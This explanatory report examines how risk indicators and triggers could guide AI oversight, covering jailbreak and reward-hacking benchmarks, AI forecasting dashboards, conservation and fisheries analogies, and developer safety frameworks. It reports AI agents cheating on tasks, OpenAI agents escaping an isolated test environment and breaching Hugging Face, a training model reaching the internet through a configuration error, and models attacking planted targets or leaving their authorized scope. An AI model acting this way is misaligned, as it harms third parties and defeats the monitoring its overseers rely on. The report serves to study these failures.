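The first two measures are the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The third, reward hacking, is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Neon's three results average 6.6%, but this figure combines rates of different events, so it isn't the probability of any one of them.

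Even a single measure needs care, because attackers may be able to try more than once. Over 50 independent attempts, a 1.4% chance of success on each gives a 51% chance of succeeding at least once, and a 5.7% chance gives 95%. The fourfold difference between Astra and Neon on the chemical test would shrink to less than twofold. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the developer doesn't stop people from trying again.

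An average across models can also mislead, because an attacker who has a choice will target the easiest model. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attacks succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the hardest of 24 models and 11.4% against the easiest.

A dashboard leaves readers to combine the results themselves, and they may choose whichever benchmark supports their view. Coverage is also uneven, since 54 models have results for the two weapons tests but only 20 have results for reward hacking. An agency could address both problems by choosing in advance which measures to report every quarter and making sure every major model is tested on them.

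Gray Swan also sells AI security services, so it could gain business if models look easy to attack. The tracker includes results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled with the name of Gray Swan's product, Cygnet. Gray Swan publishes its methods and an independence policy. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes its results hard for outsiders to check. It could give another laboratory a sample of the questions, under a confidentiality agreement, to run on the same models.

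### AI models as forecasters

Forecasters can combine kinds of evidence that have no common scale, such as test scores, news reports and new laws. Repeated forecasts of the same event can serve as an indicator. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems predict events, launched a dashboard that uses AI models as forecasters. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models make new forecasts every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

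The institute uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, taking no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The main forecast is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

The main questions are about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table gives the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), collected on 10 September, next to answers the institute's panel of human experts gave to similar questions in May and June.

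| Period | AI-caused, models | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, models | Any cause, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given | 0.04% | Not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | Not given |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The four models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The middle two averaged 6%, so both must have been between about 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore agreed fairly closely, while Opus 5's forecast was much lower.

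The dashboard also covers smaller harms, such as cyber incidents and human-caused epidemics. The threshold for these might be 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which a harm can reach through deaths, illness or economic loss.

Each model also forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, and how risks would change if progress were faster or slower. The median forecast for March 2027 was 176 points. If the score was at each model's own 75th percentile, the forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. These conditional forecasts are the least reliable part of the dashboard. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.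 Epoch AI has also changed the index's statistical model since September, so whoever scores these forecasts will have to decide which version to use.

The results can change quickly. By October, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) was reporting a probability of less than 5% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, down from 6%, although the figure for a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5%. News might have changed the models' estimates, or the same models might give slightly different answers each week.

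Changing which models are included can have the same effect. Suppose the four forecasts are 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If a new model that forecasts 8% replaces the lowest, the median rises to 7.25% although no model has changed its forecast. When it replaces a model, the institute could keep running the old one for a few weeks and publish the median with and without it, much as climate scientists run old and new instruments together. It could also ask each model the same question several times in a week to measure how much its answers vary by chance.

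### Checking the forecasts

The institute's main evidence that AI models forecast well is ForecastBench, its own test. The questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy. Epoch AI notes that nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer, so the answers can't have leaked into training data. In July 2026 an AI system reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, explains that parity here means the difference was not statistically significant, which doesn't prove that they are equally good.

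Tournament results are similar. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September. But the best entrants use software built for forecasting, and *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* estimates that this software helps as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In May, Metaculus found that models without such software were close to its crowd of users but still far behind professional forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The risk dashboard's models have tools for web research, but a specialised system's win is only weak evidence of how well they forecast.

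Good results on ordinary questions show that AI models can find information and use past frequencies sensibly, but not whether 6% is the right probability for something that has never happened. Waiting won't help much either. If no AI catastrophe occurs by the end of 2030, that outcome will favour a forecaster who said 0.47% over one who said 5% by a factor of only 1.05 (99.53% divided by 95%).

Forecasts of smaller losses are easier to check because people can observe those losses, and Harford suggests that they might also provide some information about larger risks. Suppose the models give a 20% chance to each of 30 unrelated incidents within a year. About six should happen, and 15 would be strong evidence that the models underestimate such risks. But a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars may have different causes from a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people, so models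 that forecast such cyberattacks well may still forecast the larger disasters badly.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly that no validated model or method produces these numbers. The paper supports quantitative forecasting in general, and one of its two authors advises the institute's expert panel. The objection is persuasive for the long-range figures, but the institute can still test whether its forecasts are consistent with each other. The models put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% for the next 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, which implies an average of about 0.14% a year after the first year. Unless there is reassuring news, the 12-month forecast should rise roughly fourteenfold over the next few years, or the 2030 forecast should fall.

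Shared errors are harder to detect. A median reduces the influence of one model's odd answer, but it keeps any bias that most of the models share. The four models at launch came from two developers, and they can read the same web pages, including published estimates by human experts. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.7, the four would be worth about 1.3 independent models under the formula for correlated forecasters given earlier. Nobody can measure the real correlation for catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to compare the forecasts with.

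*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on another AI forecasting system, describes using statistical calibration to counter biases in language models. For example, if events that a system considers 10% likely happen 20% of the time, its developers can raise its future forecasts. This works for common events but not for catastrophes, which provide no record to calibrate against. Adding models from other developers, and reporting each developer's models separately, would at least reveal some disagreements.

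Combining forecasts of separate risks into a total is also unsafe. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts on 24 categories of AI risk. On current trends, they judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they were all descriptions of the same event. The researchers warned against combining the figures because the categories overlap and could affect each other. The figures also aren't comparable with the dashboard's, because a disaster that kills 10% of humanity is far worse than one that costs $100 billion.

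### Updating the risk of a single system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a way to keep updating a risk estimate for one AI system while people use it. They define risk as expected harm:

*R* = Σ *L*(*ω*) × *p*(*ω*),

where *ω* is a possible outcome, *p* its probability and *L* the amount of harm it would do. A 1% chance of losing $10 million and a 0.001% chance of losing $10 billion each add $100,000 to *R*, although an insurer would treat them very differently.

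CENTRY can't observe any of these quantities directly, so it predicts how the system and its surroundings will interact and compares the prediction with what happens. If they differ, it estimates whether the likely source is the system's data, hardware or model, then updates its estimates and predicts again. It keeps normal, fast-changing behavior separate from slower changes in these three sources, so that it doesn't treat one strange answer as a lasting fault. When the estimated risk rises, it can change which data, hardware or models the system uses.

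A simplified example shows how the probability changes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a company's model has developed a fault. A certain kind of unexpected behavior occurs on 50% of days if it has and 10% if it hasn't. After one day with this behavior, the probability of a fault is

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 9%.

After a second such day, the probability of a fault rises to 34%, and after a third to 72%. But this calculation assumes that the days are independent, given whether there is a fault. If a new group of customers with unusual requests caused all three, the company would have counted the same evidence three times.

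Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behavior alone may not reveal which component is responsible, and that their three sources leave out human oversight, outside tools and interactions with other AI systems. They support CENTRY with an example and with mathematical proofs that rest on stated assumptions, but they describe no trial on a deployed system. A company could start by running CENTRY on past logs that include known faults and counting the faults it detects and the false alarms it raises.

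## Tying indicators to decisions in advance

A good estimate of risk is useful only if someone acts on it. In 2003 researchers began surveying 134 sites in Booderee National Park in southern Australia, where the greater glider, a tree-dwelling marsupial, was common. By 2005 its numbers had clearly fallen, and by 2007 nobody could find one. The surveys recorded the whole decline, but nobody had decided beforehand how large a drop would require action, even though a related glider had died out in the same park in the late 1980s.

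*Counting the books while the library burns* (Lindenmayer et al., 2013) describes 34 cases in which people monitored a species until it disappeared from an area or went extinct. The paper also examines 122 Australian recovery plans for 191 threatened species. Only five of the plans set a trigger, an indicator value at which a response agreed in advance is due.

One of the five was for the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat. When officials confirmed that its numbers had fallen sharply, they moved it to a more serious category of threat, as planned. This did little to protect the bat, which is now probably extinct. A trigger is therefore not much use unless the response can reduce the harm.

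Three years earlier, McDonald-Madden, Baxter and colleagues (2010) had argued in *Monitoring does not always count* that conservationists should sometimes not monitor at all. Killer whales off Canada's west coast declined between 1995 and 2001 for reasons that scientists did not understand well. More counts would mostly have confirmed the decline, so it made more sense to look for the cause first. The Florida scrub jay, by contrast, needs shrubs between one and two metres tall, and managers can burn the vegetation when it grows too high. Measuring the shrubs is worthwhile because managers will use their height to decide whether to burn.

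This strict test can miss some benefits. In *How monitoring matters for nature conservation*, Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues accept that formal studies have rarely found monitoring to achieve more than the same money spent directly on management. But those studies mostly consider narrow decisions about particular interventions. Routine measurements of the atmosphere revealed the ozone hole, which nobody had set out to find. An AI monitoring agency could reasonably keep part of its budget for open-ended observation and, for all other monitoring, ask which results would change its plans.

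### What a measurement is worth

The value of information is how much a measurement improves the outcome of a decision, on average. To calculate it, an agency first needs to know how likely a harm must be before acting makes sense.

Suppose an agency can pay $2 million for an emergency programme to update vulnerable servers. If a wave of AI-enabled attacks comes, the programme will avoid $20 million in losses. With a probability *p* of such a wave, the agency should act if

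*p* × 20 > 2, or *p* > 2/20 = 10%.

In general, acting is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. The loss avoided may be much smaller than the total loss. If the updates prevented only half of the $20 million in damage, they would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm exceeded 20%.

Now suppose the agency puts the chance of a wave next year at 6%. It does nothing, so its expected loss is $1.2 million. A new test would raise an alarm in 80% of years when a wave was coming and in 10% of years when none was. An alarm would raise the probability from 6% to 34%, so the agency would run the programme. On average it would spend $284,000 a year on the programme and lose $240,000 to attacks that the test missed, a total of $524,000. The test is therefore worth up to $676,000 a year.

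The same test would be worth nothing if the agency's starting estimate were 50%. Even without an alarm, the probability would be 18%, so the agency would run the programme whatever the result. The test would also be worth nothing at 0.5%, because an alarm would raise the probability only to about 4%, which is too low to justify the programme. With these costs, the agency should pay for the test only if its starting estimate is between about 1.4% and 33%.

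The calculation is much less reliable for catastrophes. A $1 billion precaution that would avoid a $1 trillion loss is justified if the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. But forecasters can't reliably distinguish 0.05% from 0.2% for an event that has never happened, so they may not be able to tell whether the probability is above that threshold.

### When most alarms are false

Most alarms are false when a harm is rare, as in the earlier example where only 4 of 15 were real. The share of false alarms is even higher if only one model in a hundred is dangerous, even with a more accurate test. Suppose the test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, 10 are dangerous, and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 safe models, so only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

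An 8% chance that a model is dangerous would rarely justify banning it, but it could justify a short delay. If holding back a release for two weeks costs $1 million and would avoid $50 million in damage from a dangerous model, the delay is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. Officials who know these numbers in advance are also less likely to lose faith in the test after repeated false alarms.

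A second test can help. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, a model that fails both has a 45% chance of being dangerous. Repeating the first test doesn't give independent errors, because a faulty task or misleading prompt will probably cause the same error again.

The agency could also set a stricter trigger that detects only 60% of dangerous models but flags just 1% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, it would give about 16 alarms, of which 6 would be correct, so an alarm would be right 38% of the time. But it would miss four dangerous models, three more than the looser trigger. The looser trigger leads to 92 more responses, so it is the better choice if catching a dangerous model avoids a loss more than about 31 times the cost of a response.

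### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger set at the dangerous level comes too late, because capability keeps growing while people collect data, decide what to do and do it. If the whole process takes *T* months and capability doubles every *D* months, then

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(*T*/*D*).

Suppose testing takes three months, officials need another three to decide, and building safeguards takes nine, for a total of 15 months. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(15/4), or about 13, before the safeguards are ready, so the trigger has to be set at about one thirteenth of the dangerous level.

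The table shows the result if experts think a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours on hacking tasks.

| Time needed to respond | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 10.9 hours | 3 hours |
| 6 months | 23.8 hours | 14.1 hours |

If drafting rules and building safeguards beforehand shortens an agency's response from 15 months to six, the agency can wait until the horizon is almost five times as long before acting when growth is fast, and it will then have better evidence that the danger is real. Without preparation, the decision alone can take years. Helmstedt and colleagues report that the greater glider's official status in Australia took six years to change from vulnerable to endangered, despite monitoring data that showed large declines.

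The formula assumes steady growth. If the best model has a horizon just under 3 hours and the next one jumps to 12 hours, less than seven of the planned 15 months remain. The margin should also cover the time between tests, since a model could cross the trigger the day after a quarterly reading.

Measurement error is another reason for a margin. Lindenmayer and his colleagues note that when the best estimate is a 30% decline, there may still be a 40% chance that the true decline is more than 50%. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was similarly uncertain, at 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A trigger set at a best estimate of 20 hours would not have gone off. An agency can instead base the trigger on probability, for instance by acting once there is a 20% chance that the horizon has passed 20 hours.

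An early trigger will sometimes be wrong, because a 3-hour horizon is far short of 40 hours and progress might slow before models get there. The agency's first response should therefore be one it won't much regret if the danger never comes.

### Fixed triggers, graded levels and expert judgement

A fixed trigger is easiest for outsiders to check. Campos and colleagues pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well safeguards work. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator has to meet its own. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tests, would need a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer couldn't reach that level, it would have to stop development until it could.

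The risk the developer accepts, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards are linked, so any two of them determine the third. Suppose the accepted risk is 1% a year. If a model would create a 10% annual risk without safeguards, the safeguards have to remove 90% of it. If the next model would create a 20% risk, they have to remove 95%. Safeguards that remove only 90% would then be too weak, even though they work as well as before.

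Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the accepted risk, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft by requiring that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They also want developers to predict before training which thresholds a model will cross, so that safeguards are ready in time. Preparing early shortens the response time in the formula above. The main weakness is still the uncertain link between test scores and real damage.

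Graded levels keep the response from depending on a single number. Lindenmayer and his colleagues suggest several responses to a falling population, from more research to moving animals into captivity. Each response corresponds to a range of decline, and the ranges overlap. The same approach could work for the hacking example, where the dangerous level is 40 hours and the doubling time is four months.

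| Time horizon | Time left | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 15 months | Start building safeguards and test every month |
| 10 hours | 8 months | Have outside testers attack the safeguards, and warn operators of critical systems |
| 20 hours | 4 months | Restrict access to vetted users, and halt training if the safeguards fail |

The early responses require little, and the most demanding one comes when the evidence is stronger. But each level needs its own response, or moving up a level will achieve as little as it did for the pipistrelle.

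Fixed numerical thresholds can also fail because nobody foresaw the danger. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI's risks are hard to predict because new abilities can appear suddenly and failures can spread between connected systems. They think regulators may do better with standards that leave room for judgement than with rules that specify exactly which information should lead to action. For example, a regulator could tighten safety standards when interim tests indicate a dangerous ability, without waiting for a full study of the probability of harm.

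Kolt and colleagues' case for acting early depends on how quickly damage grows. If a flaw in a widely used model causes $5 million of damage this month and the damage doubles every four months, the monthly damage will reach $40 million in a year. If an extra safeguard costs $1 million a month, waiting a year saves only $12 million. But if the damage stays at $500,000 a month, the safeguard costs twice as much as it saves. They therefore apply the argument only to harms likely to spread quickly, and they say researchers still have to work out the thresholds for particular cases.

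Relying on judgement is also a problem, because the people who decide may have a launch date to meet. A sensible compromise is a fixed trigger with a default response. Experts could respond before an indicator passed the trigger, but once it had, anyone who wanted to do nothing would have to give written reasons by a deadline. Experts could still correct for a misleading test, but they couldn't avoid the default response by failing to meet.

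### Acting before the threshold is visible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that some decisions may have no usable trigger. He examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI later, and lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, such as the spread of AI chips to places that nobody tracks. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and only four readily reversible.

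Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a company trains a model, what that model will be able to do. A government might recognize the point of no return only after passing it. Even a limit on the computing power used for training would weaken over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model that takes 100 units of computing power to train today would take about 33 in a year at the slowest rate and fewer than 2 at the fastest.

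Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer signals. Conservationists have sometimes done this, as when they moved northern quolls, small Australian predators, to offshore islands before invasive cane toads arrived, although no monitoring programme had set a trigger for the move.

The argument strongly supports cheap measures that keep options open, such as tracking chips or developing ways to check what data centres are running. If such a measure costs a hundredth of the loss it could avoid, a 1% chance that governments will need it is enough to justify it. But governments can't use the argument to decide when to impose a costly halt, because the claim that "we may already be close" would have been just as hard to refute several years ago. Barnett also recommends that governments track AI capabilities, since they would still need to know when to use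 the powers they had kept.

His ratings of reversibility could also help an agency decide where to put its triggers. The agency can wait for better evidence about a problem it could undo, such as a chip monitor that someone has learned to fool. But nobody can take back the public release of a model's parameters, so the check has to happen before the release.

### How OpenAI reached its Critical designation

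In 2026 OpenAI had to apply a trigger it had written in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

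OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, in February. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra, based on a few days of internal test results and experts' assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. This was close to what Kolt and colleagues recommend, because OpenAI imposed controls before it had determined whether Astra was Critical.

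OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the final answer on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have leaked into the training data. So it built a new test from 20 recent serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

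This is strong evidence of dangerous hacking ability. But although the threshold was fixed in writing, OpenAI still had to rely on expert judgement to decide whether success against a few systems amounted to "many", and so whether Astra had crossed it. That was probably unavoidable, since testing every important system would have taken far too long.

The designation did not prevent OpenAI from launching GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that false alarms from the safeguards might block users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

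OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the announcement gives no refusal rate below which OpenAI would have held the model back. Campos and colleagues would require such a number. Without one, outsiders can't check whether the safeguards improved enough to justify release.

In November OpenAI went further and released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to selected customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated this model Critical too and planned to offer it within weeks to all approved customers in its programme for advanced security work. Researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, considered highly severe. Defenders gain from such discoveries,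 so withholding the model would prevent less net harm than its power to attack suggests. But the release also shows that OpenAI uses the "Critical" rating to decide who gets access and under what safeguards, not whether anyone gets access.

The pace is a problem for governments. About seven months passed between the first High designation and the first Critical one. A government that had started a 15-month response in February would have been less than halfway through when Astra came out.

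### An incident that OpenAI found too late

OpenAI got no warning from the framework before its agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, by which time the break-in was a lagging indicator.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and its own staff's use of the strongest models, which it considered the riskiest settings. It had not applied the same monitoring to every run in which models used tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test that OpenAI was running to measure their hacking ability.

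After the incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when it had put new safety and security requirements in place. The break-in and the early test results for Astra prompted these decisions. The condition for restarting resembled a control indicator, but OpenAI wrote the requirements after the incident, so they could not have stopped the agents in July.

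One new OpenAI rule sets a default response. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams should therefore pause in doubtful cases without first having to prove the danger. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so the company has an unusually clear figure to weigh against the losses monitoring might avoid.

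OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time to stop them. But OpenAI designed the system after it knew what had happened, so detecting this incident was an easy test. To judge the system, outsiders would also need to know how often it raises alerts for harmless activity.

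A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The barrier still failed, but OpenAI learned of it while the training run was under way.

OpenAI also developed a new leading indicator from the July incident. It took the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A zero is less reassuring if there were few tests, since the true rate could still be about 3% after 100 tests without an attempt.

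OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed the hold in November. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. The hold did not stop the series, since Gray Swan's dashboard already had results for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

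### Promises to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition concerns Anthropic's position in the market, so Anthropic could treat two models with identical test results differently depending on what a rival had built. The cost-loss rule shows why a company might want this. Suppose a pause costs $1 billion and, if the model is dangerous and every developer pauses, prevents $20 billion in expected damage. The company should pause if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. If a rival would release a similar model anyway, the pause might prevent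 only $2 billion in damage, and the required probability rises to 50%.

This reasoning is coherent, but every leading developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them pauses. It also requires each company to estimate how far ahead it is of rivals whose best models may be secret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that competition can gradually weaken safety practices unless a company has strong governance. A pledge that a company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome gives the public little advance notice of what the company will do.

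Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that the company had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A company can therefore slow down without a pledge, but outsiders then have no threshold for judging whether it slowed down soon enough.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that leading developers adopt common thresholds. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. The first requirement would be that people can adequately monitor the model's behaviour. If rivals complied, a pause would again avoid most of the damage, and the probability needed to justify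 a pause would fall back toward 5%.

The choice of indicator is less convincing. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the closest available approximation to a model's "IQ". A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and improves smoothly as models grow, which makes it easy to set a threshold in advance. But as Kolt and colleagues point out, particular abilities remain hard to predict, even though the prediction error behind perplexity falls predictably with more computing power. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly at hacking if one had been trained much more on it. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and for cyberattacks it would have to rely mostly on those tests.

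## How indicators mislead oversight

An agency can follow its triggers exactly and still go wrong if the indicator behind them is misleading. Environmental scientists have seen this in several famous failures, three of which have counterparts in AI. The popular accounts of two of these three are partly wrong, which changes the lessons for people who monitor AI.

### Cod catches that stayed high

In 1977 Canada took control of fishing up to 200 miles from its coast and excluded the foreign fleets that had depleted the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Scientists tracked the recovery with research-vessel surveys and commercial catch rates (how much fish boats caught for a given amount of fishing). FRCC's *Learning from History* (1996), a review of collapsed fisheries by a Canadian advisory council, reports that catch rates off eastern Canada rose quickly. Critics accused scientists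 of underestimating the stocks, and boat owners invested in more powerful vessels with the latest fish-finding electronics.

Catch rates can stay high while a fish stock shrinks, because skippers look for dense patches of fish. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* grouped research vessels' tows by catch size. Between 1981 and 1992, the share that caught less than 100 kg rose from 76% to 97%, and the share that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. But about 1.5% of tows caught more than 500 kg up to 1992, and none did after that. If typical tows in the three groups caught 20, 300 and 1,000 kg, the average catch fell by 58%, while a skipper who could find the densest patches would have noticed no change.

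According to U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, scientists sharply lowered their estimates of the cod stock between 1987 and 1989 after re-evaluating the research survey data and losing confidence in catch rates because the fleet's technology had changed. Many people later mistook this revision for a collapse of the stock in those years. The scientists' usual rule had implied a catch of 266,000 tonnes for 1988, but after the revision it implied only 125,000 for 1989. The government allowed 235,000 anyway, and closed the fishery in 1992.

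Catch rates may deserve less blame for the collapse of northern cod than they usually get. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* re-estimated the stock's history from research surveys alone. It found that catch rates had inflated stock estimates in some years, but found no evidence that scientists' assumptions about how catch rates relate to stock size were a significant factor in the collapse. Setting the 1989 quota at almost twice what the rule implied was a failure to act on a corrected indicator.

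A similar error could affect a developer's count of the attackers it catches. Suppose its investigators review 1,000 accounts a month, chosen by a classifier trained on past attacks, and ban 50. If the number of attackers triples but the new ones use methods the classifier doesn't recognize, the investigators will still ban about 50. This is the same sampling problem as with cod, except that the steady count hides growth instead of decline. Attackers also hide on purpose, which makes the error harder to correct than it is with cod.

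Fisheries scientists deal with the problem by surveying places chosen without regard to how many fish are there. Canada's fisheries department, DFO (2025), still uses a research-vessel survey in its model of the northern cod, along with acoustic estimates from inshore waters. The equivalent for AI is the random audit of accounts described earlier. Random audits remove the bias but work poorly when misuse is rare. An audit that should find two attackers on average will find four or more about one time in seven by chance, so an inspector who found four couldn't be confident that misuse had doubled.

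### Ozone readings that looked wrong

According to the popular account, NASA missed the Antarctic ozone hole because a computer discarded the readings that showed it. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text, says that scientists programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. They found the low values in their records only after the British scientist Joe Farman had reported his own.

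Two NASA scientists who worked on the data give a different account. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain that the software flagged suspiciously low readings but kept them. The threshold was 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, according to a letter from McPeters that Pukelsheim (1990) published in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. When NASA processed the readings from October 1983, the number of flags jumped, and the team noticed within hours.

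The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life. But according to RealClimate (2017), the satellite's readings for the rest of the world looked normal, which made a fault hard to explain. The team then compared the readings with data from the South Pole station, the only ground station in Antarctica whose data it had. The station's data showed a normal 300 units where the satellite had measured less than 180. But the station's staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and scientists later withdrew the data.

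Halley Bay, a British station, had the correct readings but didn't send its data to the shared archive. In October 1983 Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm the low ozone there. That centre didn't run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone passed the question to the team that did. The team couldn't have answered yet, because it was about nine months behind and didn't process the October readings until June 1984.

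New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 finally agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a summary to a conference that December, five months before Farman and his colleagues published their discovery. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the withdrawn data and the date of the summary support them. The popular account is partly true, because the software couldn't reliably calculate ozone far below 200 units, which its designers hadn't expected.

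Testers of AI face the same dilemma when a model scores far above the trend. They will suspect leaked answers or cheating, often rightly. But when OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score on a hacking test, a new test confirmed the ability. OpenAI could run another test quickly, whereas NASA had to wait for the next Antarctic spring to check the ozone readings. Delay is also more harmful with AI, since an ability that doubles every four months grows almost fivefold in nine months.

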